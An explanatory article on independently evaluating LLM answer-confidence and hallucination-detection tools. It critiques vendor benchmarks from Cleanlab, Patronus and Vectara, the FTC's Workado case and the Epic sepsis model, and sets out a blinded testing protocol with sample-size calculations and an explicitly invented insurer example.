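| Similarity measure | GSM8K | CSQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.896 | 0.857 | 0.917 | 0.650 | 0.830 |
| Text embeddings | 0.866 | 0.849 | 0.888 | 0.642 | 0.811 |
| Contradiction model alone | 0.892 | 0.727 | 0.901 | 0.794 | 0.829 |
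| BSDetector's mix | 0.951 | 0.769 | 0.927 | 0.817 | 0.866 |

The mix has the best average across the four datasets, but without TriviaQA, word overlap would have come first, with 0.890 against 0.882. A team that had tested only on the other three datasets could reasonably have built a different tool, which would have done badly on trivia.

BSDetector is clearly worse without its step-by-step prompt, but even that version had a higher AUROC than every rival on all four datasets, though on GSM8K only by 0.837 to 0.831. Luck in choosing the design is therefore unlikely to explain BSDetector's whole lead, but it could well have raised the exact figures.

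TLM grew out of the 2023 paper, which had already used three of the five datasets in the 2024 tests (GSM8K, SVAMP and TriviaQA). Only ARC and Diagnosis were new. Across the four models from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Haiku, TLM's AUROC was on average 0.15 above that of its best rival on the three old datasets and 0.07 above it on the two new ones. TLM's design may fit the old datasets especially well, or the difference may come from the type of question, since ARC and Diagnosis both ask for a choice from a fixed list. Two new datasets are too few to tell which explanation is right.

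The choice of thresholds raises the same issue. In *Automatically Reduce Incorrect LLM Responses across OpenAI's SimpleQA Benchmark via Trustworthiness Scoring*, Goh and Mueller (2024) replaced GPT-4o's low-scoring answers with "I don't know" on more than 4,000 hard factual questions. They used thresholds of 0.25 and 0.8 and don't mention using separate data to choose them. Both are round numbers, so it seems unlikely that they were precisely tuned to the test set.

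With the threshold at 0.25, over 95% of the answers that TLM flagged were wrong. That precision is excellent, but TLM flagged only 2.4% of all answers and caught about one error in 25. Wrong answers fell from 58.5% of all questions to 56.1%. A threshold of 0.8 cut wrong answers by over 84% and right ones by just under half. Goh and Mueller present this as a way to reach an error rate below 10%, which is true as a share of all questions, but about a third of GPT-4o's remaining answers were wrong.

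### Do the questions resemble a customer's?

Cleanlab tested on public datasets, so anyone can repeat the tests, but the datasets consist mostly of trivia and school exercises. A company that processes contracts uses longer prompts and encounters different mistakes. The LLMs may also have been trained on the public questions and answers. A model that has memorised an answer will tend to repeat it, so a score based on agreement between repeated answers could look better on old public questions than on a company's private ones.

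The benchmark's model and prompt also have to resemble the customer's. BSDetector's AUROC averaged 0.85 over the eight tests in Cleanlab's paper and 0.56 over the 15 that Ou and colleagues ran later, mostly on much smaller models that had to answer without reasoning. Neither average is wrong, but a buyer could not learn much from them about a third kind of model.

TLM's best published result, an AUROC of 0.994 with GPT-4 on GSM8K, may also depend on the prompt. GPT-4 got only 46.5% of the problems right, presumably because it answered without showing its working, though the main text of the launch post doesn't give the prompt. Cleanlab's later tests support this explanation. On the same dataset, 86.8% of answers from Claude 3 Haiku, a generally weaker model, were right after Cleanlab dropped the fifth with the lowest self-ratings. Those self-ratings were no better than chance at identifying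 wrong answers, so Haiku's accuracy on the full set was probably about the same.

A customer who uses GPT-4 for calculations would normally let it reason before answering. It would then make fewer mistakes, and those that remained would be harder to catch by asking it to reason again. TLM's AUROC on GSM8K with Haiku was 0.745, which is probably a better guide to how TLM would perform for that customer than 0.994.

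### Did the rivals get a fair chance?

In the 2024 tests, every method scored the same answers from the same LLM. Goh and colleagues also tried several versions of the self-rating prompt, including rating scales up to 10 and 100, and reported the best one. Self-rating therefore had the advantage of being tuned on the test data, which TLM may also have had. The self-rating prompt also has the model explain its reasoning before it gives a rating.

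However, a self-rating takes only one extra call to the LLM, while TLM makes several. Someone willing to pay for TLM could instead average five self-ratings, which would also break many of the ties on a five-point scale. Goh and colleagues didn't test this.

In the 2023 paper, Chen and Mueller address differences in compute by writing that plain sampling remained worse than BSDetector even with twice as many samples. The table they cite doesn't support this, because it compares BSDetector with five samples to BSDetector with ten and doesn't include plain sampling. They also left out semantic entropy because it needs token probabilities, although one of their two models provided these and they used them to test a simpler method on that model.

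Cleanlab took more care with competing methods in its tests on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the LLM along with the question. In *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG*, Goh, Auner and colleagues (2024) ran every method with GPT-4o mini, including RAGAS, a popular toolkit whose default model did worse. RAGAS also failed to produce a faithfulness score for 83.5% of the answers about financial statements, many of which were single numbers. After the team replaced its models and added a full stop to answers that lacked one, the failures on that dataset disappeared. The team reported results for both the original and the repaired version.

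The choice of datasets is less transparent. All four came from HaluBench, a collection of test sets for detectors. The team left out two other parts of the collection, HaluEval and RAGTruth, because it had found significant errors in their labels. There are good reasons to distrust HaluEval, since most of its wrong answers can be identified from simple features of their wording. But the post doesn't describe the label errors or give the detectors' results on the two excluded sets. Its table of software failures includes RAGTruth, so the team did run at least RAGAS on it. Publishing the results on the excluded sets, with a warning about the labels, would have let readers see whether the exclusion changed the ranking.

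### The 2025 comparison of RAG detectors

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, a later comparison, exists in two versions. The arXiv preprint (Sardana, 2025) lists Sardana as the only author, affiliated with San Jose State University. It has no statement about competing interests, but it describes TLM as Cleanlab's and links to code in Cleanlab's repository and to a dataset by Sardana under Cleanlab's name. The version on Cleanlab's site (Sardana and Mueller, 2025), dated 7 April 2025, adds Cleanlab co-founder Jonas Mueller as an author. Because of Mueller's authorship, the comparison shouldn't count as an outside test of TLM, though a reader who sees only the preprint could easily take it for one.

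The study tested TLM, an LLM judge and three models trained as detectors: Lynx from Patronus AI, HHEM from Vectara, and Prometheus 2. TLM and the judge both used GPT-4o mini. Four of the six datasets came from HaluBench, and the study again left out the rest of HaluBench because of label errors.

In the 2025 comparison, TLM was among the leaders on all six datasets. The text describes it as the sole leader on two, one with questions about Covid-19 research and the other with questions that require counting or sorting facts from Wikipedia. On the other four, it shares the top places with the LLM judge or Prometheus. Cleanlab's 2024 RAG post, which must have been updated later, cites the comparison as "one study" that found TLM's precision and recall to be "universally higher", a stronger claim than the comparison itself makes. The comparison in turn cites the 2024 tests as "one previous study"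 in TLM's favour, so a reader who follows the links may count two independent confirmations, although neither is independent.

Some of the study's choices helped the competing tools. Sardana gave HHEM the question as well as the documents, because this improved its results, and wrote a separate scoring guide for Prometheus on each dataset. Lynx was harder to compare fairly. According to Sardana, its training data included the four datasets from HaluBench, so the study omits its results on them. This avoids giving Lynx an unfair advantage, but Cleanlab's summary chart then compares its average over the two remaining datasets with the other tools' averages over all six. The study calls those two datasets more complex, and no method did very well on one of them. Lynx also answers only PASS or FAIL, and a two-value score usually gets a lower AUROC than the same judgment on a finer scale.

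### Developers who build the tool and the benchmark

Patronus AI made both Lynx and HaluBench and presented them in the same 2024 paper. If Sardana's account of the training data is right, a good result for Lynx on HaluBench shows that it can handle more examples like those it was trained on. This holds even if no test question was in the training data, because examples from the same source share topics, formats and labelling habits, and a detector learns these in training along with the difference between right and wrong answers.

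LLMs generated HaluBench's wrong answers, according to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), which adds to the problem. These errors may differ from the ones a customer's LLM makes unprompted, and may have a recognisable style. On the two datasets where Sardana did test Lynx, it was not among the two best methods. This is weak evidence against Lynx because a competitor's co-founder helped write the comparison.

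Vectara has gone further than most developers in publishing results that are bad for its own product. It uses HHEM, a small model that judges whether a summary is faithful to its source, to rank more than 130 LLMs on a public leaderboard. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, tested HHEM on four human-labeled datasets in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). They report balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of unfaithful summaries that a detector catches and the percentage of faithful ones that it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

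| Dataset | HHEM-2.1-Open, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| AggreFact | 76.6% |
| TofuEval | 69.4% |
| RAGTruth | 64.4% |
| FaithBench | 52.6% |
| Average | 65.8% |

HHEM did only moderately well on RAGTruth even though Vectara had trained it on other examples from that dataset. Vectara keeps the rest of the training data confidential, so outsiders can't check for further overlap. HHEM's result on FaithBench is close to guessing, but this exaggerates its weakness because FaithBench uses articles on which detectors, including HHEM, disagreed most. The result therefore can't show HHEM's error rate on ordinary articles.

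The leaderboard's ranking also matched the human labels poorly. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten LLMs, HHEM ranked 16 in the opposite order from the labels, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.29 if ties are ignored. Vectara's newer method, FaithJudge, reversed six pairs, for a correlation of 0.73.

FaithJudge also reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench, far above any other detector in the paper. But its LLM judge had human labels for nine other summaries of the same article, which the other detectors lacked. Tamber and colleagues say the method needs such labels, so the 84% doesn't apply to a new document whose summaries nobody has labelled. They also tried several LLMs as the judge on FaithBench and kept the one that did best there.

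Sardana's comparison, which tested HHEM from outside Vectara, had a similar result. HHEM was not among the leaders on any of the six datasets. Part of the reason may be that HHEM checks whether an answer agrees with the documents, while the comparison tested whether the answer was correct.

### Workado: a good result on the wrong kind of text

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a consumer-protection case against Workado, which sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that Workado had neither built nor tested the model inside the tool. Two students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it for free.

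The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The advertised figure came from their test on more text of that kind. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (Sivesind and Winje, 2023) lists 98.2% for what appears to be the same model and labels the result "in-domain". Workado's customers mostly checked marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company also advertised that the tool could detect text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

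The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Their best accuracy on that text was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC's press release wrongly attributes the lower figure to "independent testing", although the complaint attributes it to the model's own developers. The release also gives 53% as the accuracy, when 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model recognised.

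The difference matters for the release's statement that the product "did no better than a coin toss". If half the test texts were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the tool correctly passed about 96% of the human-written texts, while a coin would pass 50%. In that case, the tool was bad at catching AI text but rarely accused a human writer. The advertisement was still misleading, because customers would have taken 98.3% to apply to their own kind of text.

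Workado had used the favourable result and left out the unfavourable one from the same developers, so no outsider had to run a new test to contradict the company. Under the order, which the FTC approved by three votes to none, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. It must also publish a description of that evidence within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). CyberScoop reported that Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing, and no court has tested the complaint's allegations.

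### The Epic sepsis score

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, has a score that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the score before University of Michigan researchers published an outside test in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The score's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the score missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

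Much of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic wasn't wrong in its own analysis. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when it began, while the researchers used a clinical definition that they considered more meaningful to hospitals and patients. Both sides could have calculated correctly and still got different figures for the same score.

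The first version of Epic's sepsis model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the score could rise in response to a diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this, the labels, and differences between hospitals as possible reasons for the gap between Epic's results and those of outsiders.

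Like Epic's own figure, the AUROC of 0.63 from a single outside test does not apply to every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other tests of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The score did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

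Epic released a second version in 2022, and this time an outside test supported the developer's own figures. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite a video meeting with Epic staff rather than a publication. They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The first version reached 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits.

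Even so, hospitals couldn't work out how to use the score from the good AUROCs alone. Following Epic's advice, the study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. At a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold was 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, although each had adjusted the model to its own past patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than Emory did, even with the same product and an accurate report of Emory's results.

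## How to run an independent test

A company that wants to stop reviewing some of an LLM's answers needs to run a test on its own questions, because it can't work out how many errors it will miss from a developer's AUROC or another customer's threshold. An analyst can run this test without the developer's help. For example, a hypothetical insurer uses an LLM to draft answers to customers' questions about their policies. It is choosing between three models: A, which it uses now, B, which is cheaper, and C, which costs more.

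### The protocol

1. State the decision that the score will serve. The insurer's staff now check every answer. It wants them to check only the 20% with the lowest scores, provided that at most 5% of the unread answers are wrong. Without such a statement nobody can say which result matters.
2. Draw the questions from real use. The insurer takes a random sample of the past three months' questions, including the badly worded ones. Questions that staff invent or pick by hand tend to be clearer than the ones customers send.
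3. Fix the models, prompts, labelling rule, measures and pass mark in writing before collecting any data. The plan also names the tool's version and settings. A tester who chooses the labelling rule afterwards can make almost any score look good. Sending the dated plan to somebody outside the team makes later changes visible.
4. Collect each model's answers once and have every method score those same answers. Otherwise a method may win because it had easier answers to score.
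5. Label the answers without seeing the scores. A reader who knows that an answer scored 0.95 may look less hard for mistakes, and the label then partly copies the score. The insurer also hides the models' names, shuffles the answers and has two people label some of them, to see how often they disagree.
6. Keep the data that set the threshold apart from the data that test it. The insurer uses 500 questions for tuning and 1,000 for the test. It splits by question, so that no question appears in both sets. A threshold that looks best on one set of answers partly fits the accidents of that set.
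7. Report each model and each kind of question separately, along with the number of answers that the tool failed to score.

A 2026 hospital study, *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, took the fifth step further. The three specialists who settled each patient's diagnosis did not see the LLMs' diagnoses, and the statisticians did not know which of the LLMs' diagnoses were right until the team had locked the data. The insurer's labellers can't be blinded quite as fully, because they have to read the answers.

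### Four baselines to beat

A tool is worth paying for only if it beats scores that are free or nearly free. One such score is answer length, which requires only a word count. If the tool only ties with length, it may be measuring how long-winded the answers are, or the labelling rule may favour short ones. Length is a strong baseline. When Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged over several LLM judges, it was among the best three of 14 methods in 31% of cases, compared with 25% for P(True).

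Getting the model's stated confidence takes one more request. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model give its answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, to two decimals. Asking for both at once can change the answer, so a separate request afterwards is safer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) includes a prompt for this, in which the model reads the question and the answer, analyses them briefly and gives a percentage. If a tool that makes eight calls only matches this method, the customer is paying for seven unnecessary calls.

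Average token probability, where the model provides it, costs nothing extra. A tie means that repeated sampling probably added little on these questions.

The fourth baseline uses only the question. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes such predictors, which it calls assessors. They turn each question into a list of 3,072 numbers and fit a simple classifier to the record of which questions a model got right. The insurer can do the same with its tuning questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* has an LLM predict, from the question alone, whether a named model will answer correctly. A tool that only ties with such a predictor may only be recognising hard questions. That still helps decide which questions a person should handle, but such a predictor can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

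A tool's score and a baseline score can have the same AUROC but catch different errors. A tester can check this by averaging the two scores' ranks on the tuning data. If the average has a higher AUROC than either score alone, the tool adds information to the baseline. If the two scores tie with a wide margin of error, the test was too small to show whether one is better.

### How many answers the test needs

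The number of errors matters much more than the number of answers. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC. With A for the AUROC, w for the number of wrong answers and n for the number of right ones, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (w·n),

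where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

Q₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers both score below a randomly chosen right one, and Q₂ is the chance that one randomly chosen wrong answer scores below both of two randomly chosen right ones. These terms account for the overlap between pairs. Each answer appears in many pairs, so a single wrong answer with a high score puts hundreds of them in the wrong order.

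Take an AUROC of 0.80 and 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64, so

SE² = (0.16 + 49 × 0.0267 + 949 × 0.0711) / 47,500 = 0.00145.

The standard error is 0.038, so the 95% interval is about ±0.075 (1.96 standard errors on either side). With 500 wrong answers out of 1,000, the interval is about ±0.03. Collecting more right answers hardly narrows the interval. With 50 wrong answers and a million right ones, it would still be ±0.074.

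| Accuracy | Answers needed for ±0.05 at an AUROC of 0.80 | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 300 | 150 |
| 80% | about 600 | 120 |
| 95% | about 2,230 | 112 |
| 99% | about 11,000 | 110 |

The formulas for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular shape for the two distributions of scores. Hanley and McNeil's finding that the shape makes little difference holds for groups of equal size, but not for 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones. Treating the right answers as the "abnormal" group instead gives an interval of ±0.048, and assuming two equally wide bell curves gives about ±0.06. It is sensible to plan with the widest of these intervals and compute the final one from the data.

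The usual way to compute a 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is the bootstrap. For a test of 1,000 questions, a program draws 1,000 of them at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the AUROC. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

### Comparing two tools, and answers that share a question

When two tools score the same answers, their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together across bootstrap samples. A paired comparison accounts for this by computing the difference between the AUROCs in each sample. For example, if each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03 and their correlation is 0.8, treating them as independent gives a 95% margin of error of ±0.083 on the difference, which is too wide to distinguish a lead of 0.05 from chance. The paired comparison narrows the margin to ±0.037, which is enough to detect that lead.

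*Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases a paired comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell an AUC of 0.80 from one of 0.90, a tester needs between 36 and 142 wrong answers and as many right ones. Telling 0.80 from 0.82 takes between 909 and 3,709 of each. The lower figures apply when the two tools' scores correlate strongly and use a fine scale. Few companies will ever collect 909 errors, so a developer's claim to lead by 0.02 is of no use to most of them.

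A paired comparison requires both methods to score the same answers. *Pinocchio* (2026) follows this rule by testing its method against rivals on 1,953 examples and leaving two other methods out of the significance tests because they ran on a smaller set. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) pairs its methods by question but judges each one on its own predicted answer. Its two families of methods differ by 0.058 to 0.177 in AUROC, and part of that gap could come from differences in the answers.

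Making more comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. Three models and four baselines make 12 comparisons. If the tool were no better than any baseline, there would be up to a 46% chance that at least one of 12 independent 95% intervals excluded zero. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports intervals for many models and datasets without correcting for multiple comparisons, and rightly calls them exploratory. The insurer avoids most of this problem by comparing the tool only with the baseline that did best on the tuning questions, which leaves one comparison per model.

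Answers to the same question are not independent. If a tester asks 200 questions five times each and every model gives the same answer every time, the 1,000 answers provide no more evidence than 200 would, and the true margin is 2.2 times as wide as the formula gives. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate standard errors for answers grouped in this way, and *evalci* (2026) cites that paper's finding that these errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem by resampling whole questions. When three models answer the same questions, the program draws a question and includes all three answers to it. This matters for any statement that combines or compares the models, such as "the tool works better on A than on C".

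### The insurer's results

The tool passes the insurer's test if the 95% interval for the error rate among unread answers is entirely below 5% and the interval for the tool's lead over the best baseline is entirely above zero. The results below are invented and cover the 1,000 test questions, with 95% intervals in brackets. For simplicity, the example assumes that the thresholds from the tuning data let through exactly 800 answers from each model.

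| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% (88 to 92) | 70% (67 to 73) | 97% (96 to 98) |
| r | 0.47 (0.42 to 0.53) | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.60) | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.30) |
| AUROC | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.94) | 0.85 (0.82 to 0.88) | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) |
| Best baseline | stated confidence, 0.82 | question only, 0.84 | stated confidence, 0.80 |
| Lead over it | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.13) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) |
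| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.06) | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) |
| Error rate at 80% coverage | 3.0% (2.0 to 4.4) | 18.8% (16.2 to 21.6) | 1.1% (0.6 to 2.1) |
| Verdict | use the tool | don't use it | no tool needed |

The tool passes on model A. The 200 answers staff read contain 76 of the 100 errors, which leaves 24 errors in the 800 unread answers, or 3%. Selecting answers by stated confidence instead would have left about 39 errors, or 4.9%, with an interval that reaches well above 5%.

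Model B fails the test despite having the highest correlation of the three. The tool ranks B's answers fairly well, but B makes so many errors that 150 remain among the 800 unread answers. Staff would have to read about two thirds of all the answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. The tool also doesn't clearly outperform a predictor without access to the answers, so most of its success may come from recognising difficult questions. The calibration error of 0.15 is another reason not to read its scores on B as probabilities.

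Model C has an error rate of 3.0%, with an interval from 2.1% to 4.3%, so the insurer would meet its limit without checking any answers. Its 30 errors are too few to tell whether the tool beats stated confidence on C. The insurer could still use the tool to lower the error rate to 1.1%, which would mean reading 200 answers to find 21 errors, but that is a different decision from the one in the plan. The remaining choice between A with the tool and C without it depends on what the model, the tool and the staff cost.

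### Open toolkits

The insurer can use the scoring methods in CVS Health's UQLM instead of writing its own. Bouchard and colleagues note that UQLM can score answers a user already has, which makes it easy to give every method the same answers. The accompanying study found that the ranking of UQLM's scorers varies a good deal between datasets, which is another reason to test several scorers.

Two features of UQLM can distort a test. The "use_best" option, shown in the code examples on UQLM's page, makes the package return the answer it rates most certain instead of the original, which changes the answers being tested. If the user tunes a combined score without supplying a grading rule, the original LLM grades its own answers against the answer key.

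LM-Polygraph is a similar framework for researchers. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced it with an extensible benchmark, and *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) used it for a larger comparison. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, the software computes the answers, samples and token probabilities once per question for all the methods to use. LM-Polygraph's scores measure uncertainty, so a higher score suggests a less reliable answer, and many scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the 2023 paper's example, the answer "President of the United States" gets −6.86. A tester has to reverse the sign of the scores before computing r or AUROC, and convert them into probabilities before computing a calibration error.

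The free Python library *evalci* does paired and clustered statistical comparisons. It suits measures that have a value for each question, such as accuracy. AUROC is calculated from pairs of answers instead, so a short custom bootstrap script may be simpler. Whichever toolkit they use, testers need to supply the labels and choose the pass mark themselves.

### What reporting guidelines require

Medicine has the most developed rules for publishing such tests. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, cover tests that diagnose a condition. Over 240 people took part in drafting it, and Sounderajah and colleagues added or changed 18 items relative to the 2015 version. Researchers have to report, among other things:

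- which thresholds they fixed in advance and which they explored afterwards
- whether the people who decided the right answers could see the test's results
- the planned sample size and the reason for it
- how any outside data differ from the data used in development
- intervals for the results, and commercial interests.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers LLMs in health care. Its 19 main items include the model's name and version, the prompts and settings, and the number of labellers and how well they agreed. For closed models, researchers also give the date they ran the test, since a company can change a model without changing its name.

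Both guidelines set out what a study should disclose, so a study whose labellers saw every score can comply by saying so. Researchers can also leave items blank. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* that one team filed with a preprint has no entries for planned sample size or commercial interests.

The guidelines can still be used outside diagnosis. *AUDIT-AI* applies STARD-AI to commercial AI detectors whose makers don't disclose how they built them. The researchers recorded the exact versions and set thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% in their analysis plan. An outsider testing a closed scoring tool can do the same.

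### When to test again

A new model version, tool version or prompt calls for a new test. So does a new group of users, because they ask different questions, which can change the results. In *Why Don't You Know?*, for example, adding questions with missing details lowered the AUROC of all 16 scoring methods on one Llama model. Adding questions with several right answers as well lowered the best AUROC from 0.872 to 0.788, and a different method came first.

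Repeating the test takes less work than running it the first time. The insurer can put its old questions to the new model and label only the answers that differ in substance. If the users have changed, it also needs new questions. Between tests, staff should label a small random sample of the unread answers, because the answers they already check can't be used to estimate how many errors get through. Fifty a month is too few to judge month by month, since if the error rate rose from 3% to 6%, staff would find about three errors instead of one or two. Over a year, they would find about 36 instead of 18.

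### A version for small users

The insurer had to label 4,500 answers, which takes 150 hours at two minutes each. A small law office or clinic can reasonably object that this is disproportionate. The objection is strongest when labeling requires an expert, because the expert's time may cost more than the tool would save.

An office considering such a tool presumably reads every answer already, so much of the labelling can be done as part of that work. For a few weeks, it can record whether each answer is correct while the scores stay hidden. A minimal test uses one model, one kind of question and the next 200 answers. The office first writes down the error rate it would accept. It then scores the answers using both the tool and the model's stated confidence, and counts the errors among the 160 answers that each method scores highest. Labelling all 200 takes under seven hours, even if nobody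 was reading the answers before.

If 30 of the 200 answers are wrong and the tool has an AUROC of 0.80, the margin of error is about ±0.10. That is enough to distinguish the tool from guessing, but not from a baseline with an AUROC of 0.75. If 14 of the 160 answers are wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 14%. Even if none are wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

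A small test can't reliably rank several tools. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compared methods on 30 questions that call for long answers. Averaging over parts of the data put one method first, with an AUROC of 0.731, but pooling the same data lowered its AUROC to 0.688 and put another method first, with 0.728.

An office that finds only three errors in 200 answers has learned almost nothing about the tool. These results suggest that the model is wrong about 1.5% of the time, though, so the office may not need a tool. An office that can't run this test can still use the scores to decide which answers to read first, as long as someone also reads the rest.
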